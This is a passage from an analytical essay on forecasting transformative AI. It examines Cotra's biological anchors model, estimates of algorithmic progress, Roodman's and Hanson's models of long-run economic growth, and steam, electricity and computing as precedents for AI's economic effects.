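| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption | 31 | 2051 |
| 1.7-fold | ImageNet, without her adjustment | 24 | 2044 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's measurement | 16 | 2036 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 11 | 2031 |

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Models from different years are hard to compare because most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before models master them. The paper therefore places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This makes it possible to estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same capability as an older one.

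Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, criticised the model in 2022 for treating inputs such as algorithmic progress and the halving time of compute prices as fixed numbers instead of distributions. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. In the table, changing a single input moves the date by 20 years, which supports his criticism. Cotra's aggressive settings show that she knew the inputs could be wrong, but her headline distribution did not fully include that uncertainty. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

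There is still no agreed figure for algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the forum version replies that a few large, inefficient models, notably Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produce most of this effect, because almost any later model matches them with far less compute. In any case, copying a known result is easier than achieving it first, so catch-up progress is the wrong measure for Cotra's model, which requires an estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls *before* anyone has achieved it.

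In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress.

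This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's view that AI's improvement since 2020 came from building giant data centres. He uses figures of 3.6-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, so algorithms account for slightly less than half of the improvement. If efficiency grew sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the algorithms' share is 58%. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the data centres may have contributed mainly by letting researchers run more experiments.

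Multiplying compute by efficiency is a simplification. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines software progress as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given capability, and that reduction can depend on the model's size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that its advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale.

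If algorithmic gains depend on scale, the forecast from Cotra's model could shift in either direction. Most of her anchors are above 10^30 operations, where new algorithms may save more compute than anyone has measured on smaller models, which would bring the forecast date forward. But if some gains appear only because developers keep building larger models, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress and push the date back.

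### Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable.

Alexander replies that this is one background assumption among many, like assuming that no asteroid hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date. The comparison is poor because asteroid strikes are extremely unlikely, while many engineers in 2020 expected chip improvements to slow.

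Cotra's own inputs strongly support the objection. If hardware prices had stopped falling in 2020, spending could still have risen from GPT-3's $4.6 million to about $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP. That increase would have supplied 4.6 of the 12 orders of magnitude needed. Better algorithms would have had to supply the other 7.4, which would take about 60 years at the rate she assumed and move the date from 2051 to around 2080.

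With algorithms improving threefold a year, freezing hardware prices delays the date only from 2036 to 2039. Nostalgebraist was right about Cotra's original model, but faster algorithmic progress has made Moore's law much less important. He also mentioned in passing that her algorithmic forecast rested on very little research, and this criticism turned out to matter more.

### Letting AI speed up its own development

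In Cotra's model, AI does not help with AI research until a transformative system exists. Davidson dropped this assumption in his 2023 Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds. He simulated an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks, including research on algorithms and chips, and so speeds up its own improvement.

He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, though anything from 10 to 100 million times more seemed plausible. Crossing this gap takes eight years in a simple version of the model where only human investment drives progress, and a median of three years in the full simulation.

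Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute required, but his median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 from her model. Besides automation, he allowed for more spending and for running very large numbers of AI copies. The framework does not treat data as a separate input and ignores delays between developing AI and using it.

In 2025 Crox updated this model, moving the date when AI could automate the whole economy in its central scenario from around 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those figures alone moved the date only to late 2034.

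The rest came from a second change, which lowered the compute requirement for full automation. Davidson had assumed it would take about 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's assumptions about how automation increases with effective compute to calculate how much more was needed. This gave a requirement of 2 × 10^32 operations, a 5,000-fold reduction. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028, before he allowed for slower growth in investment.

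Crox extrapolated the new requirement from current AI systems, so it has no direct connection to the brain. But it still depends on his judgement of what share of tasks AI could automate, which nobody had measured well. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

Epoch AI's earlier *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps the projections of investment, hardware and algorithms but replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. It uses these laws to estimate the training compute required. The approach assumes that a model could do a human expert's work if nobody could distinguish its writing from the expert's, even over a long document.

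### Whether brains are relevant to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs is not evidence about the amount the other needs. He also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant before developers reached the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that he expected AI earlier than Cotra did and had offered an economist even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

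The comparison with watts shows that matching the brain on some measure is not enough to forecast transformative AI. There is more reason to think compute is relevant than power, because there is independent evidence that neural networks improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. Many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to use them. This evidence supports treating compute as the main input, but it doesn't show that the brain is a good guide to how much is needed, which is what Yudkowsky mainly disputed.

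The brain comparison has had some success. Karnofsky noted in 2021 that GPT-3 was, by Cotra's estimate, a little smaller than a mouse brain, and that models 100 to 1,000 times larger would start to approach the human brain in size. He suggested that AI might then soon learn to do anything a person can do with about a second of thought. That has held up fairly well for text and image tasks, but it is weak support for the anchors because developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, and AI also does much work that takes people hours.

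As of February 2026, Alexander saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted. Progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, and part of his reasoning did not depend on what the new method would be. He argued that if deep learning looked likely to take until the 2050s, people would search hard for something better and probably find it, so AI might arrive early even if deep learning was slow.

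Karnofsky offers a different defence in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful because he thinks it sets limits on the date. Training one enormous model by trial and error is a wasteful way to build transformative AI. If even that becomes affordable this century, anyone who forecasts a later date needs a reason to think that neither this approach nor a more efficient one will work.

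Cotra's figures support this. Even the evolution anchor becomes affordable around 2077 at her slow rate of algorithmic progress, with the limits on spending and hardware prices included but no limit on algorithms. The bound is not strict, however. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the 10^41 operations cover only the animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution would also mean simulating the animals' environment, which could take far more computation. Karnofsky himself notes that developers also need a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the right tasks, which compute alone doesn't provide.

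The model has not failed if it is read as a loose upper limit, since AGI in 2030 would be consistent with it. But an upper limit gives little information about how much earlier AGI might arrive, and people planning for the future mostly used the median.

### Sound anchors or luck

Alexander thinks the anchors may have been sound overall even though several were odd. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He can't tell whether the method worked or Cotra was lucky.

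The cancellation is weaker evidence for the median than it seems. Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight and put other anchors on both sides of it, so removing those anchors was bound to leave the median roughly unchanged. The median doesn't depend on them, but that would also be true if every anchor were a million times too high.

Alexander also argues that we can rule out the shortest horizon, because AI already handles tasks that take people seconds or even hours and is still not AGI. But he confuses the length of a task with the effective horizon length, which is how long it takes during training to find out whether a change helped. Language models that learned mostly by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people a day, which is, if anything, a reason to give the short horizon more weight.

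A better test is how much effective compute developers have already used. Take a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations, Kaplan's upper figure for most Claude models. Six years of threefold annual algorithmic gains make those operations worth about 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms, and sixfold annual gains make them worth 5 × 10^30. Both figures fall between the centres of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Cotra's low weight of 5% on the lifetime anchor has held up reasonably well, and because of it the lack of transformative AI so far hardly counts against her distribution. The person who gave every order of magnitude equal probability would have put the chance of success by now at 31% or 41%, depending on the algorithmic rate.

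On the same figures, the middle of Cotra's distribution, 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, is now 4.8 to 6.6 orders away. If compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, developers will reach it in 2033 with threefold annual algorithmic gains, or in 2030 with sixfold gains. Combining her prior over the compute required with this faster growth gives dates about 20 years earlier than those she published.

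It will be hard to establish whether that prior is correct even after transformative AI has been developed, because estimates of effective compute depend on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Over ten years, the difference between threefold and sixfold annual gains compounds to a factor of about 1,000. If developers train the first transformative model in 2030, its effective training compute could be 6 × 10^33 operations at the lower rate, between the genome and medium-horizon anchors, or 7 × 10^36 at the higher rate, close to the long-horizon anchor.

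## Long-run economic growth: 150 steady years or 10,000 accelerating ones

Forecasters can use biological anchors to estimate what it takes to build transformative AI, or they can start from its effects. If transformative AI means AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, the natural reference class is past changes in growth. The size of that class depends on how far back the record goes.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, and the Great Depression was the only real departure from the trend. World output, which also rises as population grows and poorer countries catch up, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Explosive growth of 30% a year looks absurd next to these figures. Even China, which could adopt technology that richer countries had already developed, averaged only 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018.

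Davidson (2021) compares this record with a longer one in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Someone in 1750 who assumed that growth could not exceed past rates would have wrongly ruled out the rates of the twentieth century.

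The two records also measure different things, since the steady one is income per person in the richest countries and the accelerating one is total world output. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grew at a steady 1.7% throughout, growth in total American output fell from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%.

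Davidson calls the forecast that extends the short record the standard story, and the one that extends the long record the explosive growth story. He also describes an ignorance story, for people who trust neither forecast. On this view, growth has risen a great deal before and nobody fully understands why, so we shouldn't rule out another rise.

Most economists expect steady growth to continue. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, so the survey partly measures what people conclude from that short record.

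### When growth rises with size

The simplest model of accelerating growth is

dY/dt = aY^(1 + b),

where Y is output and a is a constant. The growth rate is then aY^b, so b controls how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. With b at 0, growth is a constant percentage. With b at 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Growth with b above 0 is often called hyperbolic.

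Solving the equation gives

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt,

where Y₀ is output today. When the right-hand side reaches zero, output is infinite. Since today's growth rate g equals aY₀^b, this happens after 1/(b × g) years. The time it takes growth to rise from g to a higher rate h is (1/g − 1/h)/b.

| b | Effect on the growth rate when output doubles | Years from 3% growth to 30% | Years from 3% growth to infinite output |
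|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 60 | 67 |
| 0.55 | Rises by 46% | 55 | 61 |
| 1 | Doubles | 30 | 33 |

Infinite output is impossible, so the last column can't be a forecast. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made this point jokingly in 1960 by applying the same equation to world population and announcing that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

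The equation breaks down because it assumes that each gain in output turns into new machines and ideas at once, and that the ideas spread around the world instantly. It also ignores limits on energy and materials. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language account of the same research, adds natural resources that the economy uses up, and the simulated explosion turns into a collapse.

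An economy on this path reaches 30% growth when nine-tenths of the time to infinite output has passed, so the model could break down before output becomes infinite and still be right about explosive growth. It could also break down at 5% growth, and we can't tell from the equation which will happen.

### Roodman's date of 2047

Roodman fitted a version of this equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His series begins at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The shocks represent events like the Black Death and allow for histories in which people invented the wheel a thousand years earlier or later.

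Roodman estimated b at 0.55. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That probability leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, which is much larger. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the explosion possible rather than almost certain. Davidson used the same model to forecast the first year of 30% growth, and got a median of 2043 and an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

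With b at 0.55, the formula above gives 5,450 years for growth to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and 545 years for it to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Both are close to what happened. The next tenfold rise, to 30%, should have taken 55 years, but growth first passed 3% more than a century ago and is still about 3%.

This failure also explains why Roodman's date is so early. For output to become infinite 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 had to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%. Davidson likewise found that the model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, about twice the real one. Starting from the actual 3% moves the date of 30% growth to 2074. Davidson's variant, which starts from recent growth, has a median of 2082 and an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Even these dates get later each year that growth stays at 3%, because an economy growing at that rate is always 55 years away from 30%.

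The choice of data matters too.

| Data Roodman used | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (his preferred series) | 2047 |
| The same, with uncertain figures raised | 2043 |
| The same, with uncertain figures lowered | 2050 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
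| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The model fits income per person so badly that, when started in 10,000 BCE, it typically explodes by 6600 BCE. When Davidson instead shortened the output series, the model still gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability above 50% if the series began in 1300 or earlier, but not if it began in 1600. The forecast of explosive growth therefore depends on several centuries of premodern data, which are the figures historians trust least.

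Roodman also checked his model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions. Since 1990 it has been consistently low relative to them. If the model were right, the misses would be scattered at random. A run of high values followed by a run of low ones looks more like a sudden jump in growth that then levelled off.

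### Hanson's sequence of jumps

Robin Hanson had already modelled history as a series of such jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted three periods of steady growth, with transitions between them, to estimates of world output going back two million years.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Year it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
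| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and each multiplied world output by a few hundred. If the next mode speeds growth up by a similar factor, output will double every one to two weeks. In another version of the paper, Hanson gives the doubling time in days.

To date the next transition, Hanson assumes the industrial mode will last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did. One way of counting doublings gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode he uses, and the other gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Two of those six dates had already passed when he wrote. When he tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable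 than his estimates of growth rates.

Hanson's industrial mode also has a problem. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11% a year, which the world has never come close to. Hanson says this is because the change from farming to industry is slow and still under way. But in his formula, growth at the crossover is the average of the old and new rates, which implies about 5.5% in 2020. Actual growth was well below that even before the pandemic.

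How we interpret the past century depends on whether we model economic growth as a curve or a series of jumps. Steady growth since 1900 is evidence against Roodman's model, because under that model the growth rate should have kept rising. In a model like Hanson's, growth is steady until the next mode takes over, so a century of steady growth is little evidence against another jump. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* draws the same contrast. If growth comes in jumps, we should expect slower growth for now, but a much faster mode may follow. However, this view relies on a very small sample, since Hanson has only two transitions to learn from, or three if he includes the growth of animal brains before humans existed.

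### The quality of the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there is a long-run trend of accelerating growth to extrapolate. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seems to come from one speculative paragraph in a book. A single transition fits the evidence at least as well as long-run acceleration does, and would give less reason to expect growth to speed up again.

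Roodman's test of raising and lowering the uncertain figures doesn't answer this. The date moves by only three or four years because almost any series with slow growth in ancient times and fast growth today will produce an explosion. Davidson accepts that bad data barely affect the model's predictions but weaken the reasons for believing them. He thinks growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

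The commenter who replied in most detail to Garfinkel's post agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are close to useless for this purpose, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of year 1 would distort the comparison with earlier growth. But discarding bad data leaves people with their priors, and the commenter considers continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis, because a model with several periods of constant growth needs more adjustable parameters. Such a model also fits the years since 1500 badly, when the data are better and growth kept rising over centuries. Garfinkel proposes a slow transition, however, which weakens this last point. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky judges the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

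Garfinkel seems right about the ancient evidence, but this shows only that we know little about growth in the distant past. It doesn't show that the acceleration since 1500 was the last. As Davidson points out, anyone who thinks growth has risen in jumps and wants to rule out another has to explain why the jumps have stopped.

Some economists also question the steady record. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital, grows by a constant *amount* each year rather than by the constant percentage economists usually assume. This corresponds to setting b to −1 for productivity. Productivity that grows by 1% this year would then grow by only 0.5% a year a century from now. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same result with further tests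 and find that professional forecasts also follow the additive pattern.

Philippon also found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which weakens this apparent evidence against explosive growth. The 1930 increase falls in the middle of the 150 supposedly steady years.

### Why the acceleration stopped

A better way to choose between the records is to ask what caused the acceleration and whether that cause still operates. The standard explanation is that many people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one can use a given plough.

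Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times the output to reinvest, the next generation adds four units of each input instead of one. This triples each input, from two units to six, and raises output ninefold, to 36.

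For growth to keep accelerating, more output has to lead to more people, who then have more ideas. Through most of history it did, because extra food allowed populations to grow. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke this feedback loop. Davidson thinks this is the most likely reason that growth stopped accelerating. The global slowdown came later, as fertility fell elsewhere. World output grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. With b at 0.55, that should have made growth two and a half times as fast, but the growth rate did not rise at all.

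The alternative explanation is that ideas became harder to find. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which both Davidson and Garfinkel discuss, makes it possible to compare the two. In its simplest form, technology A improves according to dA/dt = δpA^φ, where p is population and φ has the same meaning as in the Jones model behind Davidson's research trials. Population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Working through the algebra gives

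b = 1 − (1 − φ) × s,

where s is the share of output due to land and other inputs that people can't make more of.

| How φ was chosen | b if fixed inputs account for a third of output | b if they account for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, from a model of the very long run | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| −2.1, from American research since 1930 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

Garfinkel reports that when he estimates a key parameter from recent data, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. The lower left cell shows how that can happen. But the one-third share for land is a high estimate, taken from contracts between farmers and landlords. With a smaller share, growth accelerates even if ideas are as hard to find as they have been recently, as long as more output still leads to more people.

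When population no longer responds to output, the same equation implies that technology grows steadily at 1/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. With φ at −2.1 and the number of researchers growing by 4.3% a year, technology improves by 1.4% a year. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.3%. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to this kind of explanation for the century of steady growth. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, the explanation implies that economic growth will also slow without advanced AI. On this view, neither the 150-year record nor the 10,000-year record is a good guide to the rest of the century.

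Kremer offered evidence for the link between people and ideas that doesn't depend on ancient output figures. Rising seas separated five regions about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their order by level of technology exactly matched their order by initial population. The two orders would match by chance once in 120 times. But there may be other explanations, such as Eurasia having better plants and animals to domesticate.

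### If AI can do the work

AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems can replace workers, including researchers, then more output funds more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output. Davidson therefore considers the long record relevant again if, and only if, such AI exists.

This argument doesn't require output to approach infinity. In one of Davidson's more cautious models, technology improves at a fixed rate g whatever AI does, and the number of human workers stays constant. Long-run growth is then g × c/(1 − c), where c is the share of output due to capital, including machines that do work humans used to do. Suppose capital's share starts at 40%, with labour at 50% and fixed resources at 10%.

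| Share of human work that machines take over | Long-run growth | Compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67g | – |
| Half | 1.9g | 2.8 times as fast |
| 80% | 4g | 6 times |
| 94% | 6.7g | 10 times |
| All | 9g | 13.5 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. In a related model by Hanson, computers do all human work and keep improving at the pace of Moore's law, and growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

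Even this model may overstate the effect of partial automation, because it lets plentiful output from automated tasks make up for scarcity elsewhere. Philippe Aghion and colleagues considered the case where every task is essential, so the tasks people still do limit total output. This would explain why a century of automation hasn't raised growth. Farms became far more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming shrank to a small part of the economy.

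A bottleneck of this kind limits how far output can rise, but for a while it may not limit how fast. Suppose that one-tenth of all work must stay human and nothing else can substitute for it. Once machines do the rest, every worker can move to that tenth, and output rises at most tenfold. If half of all work must stay human, output at most doubles. A tenfold rise allows almost nine years of growth at 30% if automation happens fast enough, but growth of under 5% a year if the rise is spread over fifty years.

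Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* leaves open questions about the speed of automation, regulation, and physical limits on production. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think high confidence in it is unwarranted. Davidson reaches a similar view. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, and notes that a single country willing to remove the obstacles might be enough to drive up the world total.

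### What this says about dates

William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for early signs of explosive growth, such as whether capital's share of income is rising fast enough, and applied them to American data up to about 2014. Five pointed away from explosive growth, and simple extrapolation of the other two put it around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040. But the data predate today's AI systems, and national statistics may take decades to reflect a new technology anyway.

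To date explosive growth, the growth models need an assumption about when AI will be able to replace workers, so using the resulting date as evidence about when AI will arrive would be circular. Davidson's variant of Roodman's model, for example, gives a median of 2082 for explosive growth, but he would move it to about 2110 for someone who expects AI to have no effect on growth for another thirty years.

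Davidson gives explosive growth this century a chance of "at least 10%", and elsewhere in the same report about 30%. The "at least 10%" also depends on AI timelines, because he multiplies the chance that advanced AI arrives in time by the chance that explosive growth follows, which he puts above one third. The economic history is mainly evidence about whether explosive growth would follow. For the chance that AI arrives in time, he cites his own prior, which gave human-level AI about a 15% chance by 2080; a survey of AI researchers, which gave 30% or 60% depending on the wording; and Cotra's model, which gave about 70%. Multiplying each by one third gives a 5%, 10%, 20% or 23% chance of explosive growth from AI developed by 2080.

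## General-purpose technologies: steam, electricity and computers as precedents

Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth usually compare it with steam, electricity and computers. Each took decades to spread to almost every industry, and none pushed growth anywhere near 30% a year.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named this class of technology in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) and defined it by three traits: many industries use the technology, it has a lot of room to improve, and it makes research in those industries more productive. Electric motors, for example, ran existing machines more cheaply and also made it worth inventing new ones, such as the domestic refrigerator.

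AI appears to be a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has all three traits and expect it to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

### How often they appear

The best-known list of general-purpose technologies is in *Economic Transformations* (2005), where Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar name 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Ten came before 1750, and thirteen came between 1750 and 2000, a rate of one every 19 years in that period. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives only seven historical examples, including the discipline of chemical engineering. Counting only steam, electricity and computing gives about one every 80 years.

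These rates are of little use for predicting when AI will become transformative, because AI already belongs to the class. A more useful figure is the share of members that changed growth as much as transformative AI would. On the list of 24, four entries qualify, or one in six: the domestication of plants and the domestication of animals, which produced the farming revolution, and the steam engine and the factory system, which are the entries most closely tied to the industrial revolution. None of the twelve later entries had a comparable effect, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 14 chance. On the short list of three, the share is one in three, but only if steam deserves the credit for the industrial revolution.

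### Eighty years for steam, forty for electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam did not catch up with water power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. In 1870 mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on productivity at about 80 years.

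The main reason was that early engines burned too much coal to compete with water wheels. Engines before Watt's needed 30 pounds of coal to do what his did with 12.5. High-pressure engines lowered the amount to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth, but they needed better boilers, which textile mills could not get until the 1840s.

Electricity took about 40 years, for a different reason. Commercial power stations opened in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half roughly two decades later. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that drove every machine through belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a single large motor and kept the shaft, which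 saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and spread them over a single storey. That often required a new building, and many owners waited until the old one wore out.

Computing was faster still, taking about 25 years from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the delay should not have puzzled anyone, since computers were affecting productivity quickly compared with steam.

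Lags of 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for computers suggest that AI's might be around 15, but all of these figures depend on the start date chosen. Steam's lag is almost 140 years if counted from the first commercial steam engine in 1712, and computing's is 50 if counted from the first digital computer. A 15-year lag for AI would end in 2027 if it began with deep learning in 2012, or in 2037 if it began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

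### How much they added to productivity

Crafts measures a technology's contribution to growth by adding up the savings it brought and the extra equipment it gave each worker. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by 9.7 million horsepower gives £38 million, or 1.84% of British GDP. Spread over 40 years, that saving added about 0.05% a year to growth.

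Even with railways and the growing number of engines, steam's contribution to growth in British labour productivity (output per hour of work) peaked at about 0.4% a year, between 1850 and 1870. Electricity added roughly 1% a year in the United States in the 1920s, mostly through reorganised factories. Computing and communications equipment added 0.68% a year there between 1974 and 1990, before the 1990s boom. If AI performs like these precedents, it will raise annual growth from 2% to about 3%.

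The figures also complicate the usual definition of transformative AI, which uses the industrial revolution as its benchmark. Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity before 1830, and total factor productivity in Britain grew by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1830. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run. A forecaster who looked only at each technology's contribution in its first decades would therefore have missed this method, the most important development of the period.

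### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the fullest case for putting AI in the reference class of general-purpose technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

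Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating three stages. Invention produces methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In diffusion, people start using the products and then slowly change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own timescale, and that institutions and regulators limit the speed of diffusion. The two expect adoption to trail capability by decades where mistakes are dangerous. They also consider benchmark scores a poor guide to economic impact, because benchmarks measure progress in methods rather than how useful the products are.

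Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified this position without abandoning it. In May 2025 they published a follow-up arguing that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of capability will bring sudden effects, and in September they added a guide to the original essay. They made a larger concession later that year in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Lifland and other AI 2027 contributors. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive, which the history of steam and electricity can't settle.

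### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. *AI Economics* (2026) splits the calculation into four factors:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × saving on labour.

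Acemoglu multiplies 19.9% by 23% to get 4.6% of all tasks, which MIT Sloan's summary of the paper rounds to 5%. He then multiplies 53.5% by 27% to get an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The estimated gain in GDP is slightly larger, around 1%, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

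The next table keeps labour's share of costs at 53.5% and changes the other inputs.

| Share of all tasks AI does profitably | Ten-year gain if AI saves 27% of labour costs | If it saves 50% | If it saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 19.9% (every task he counts as exposed) | 2.9% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
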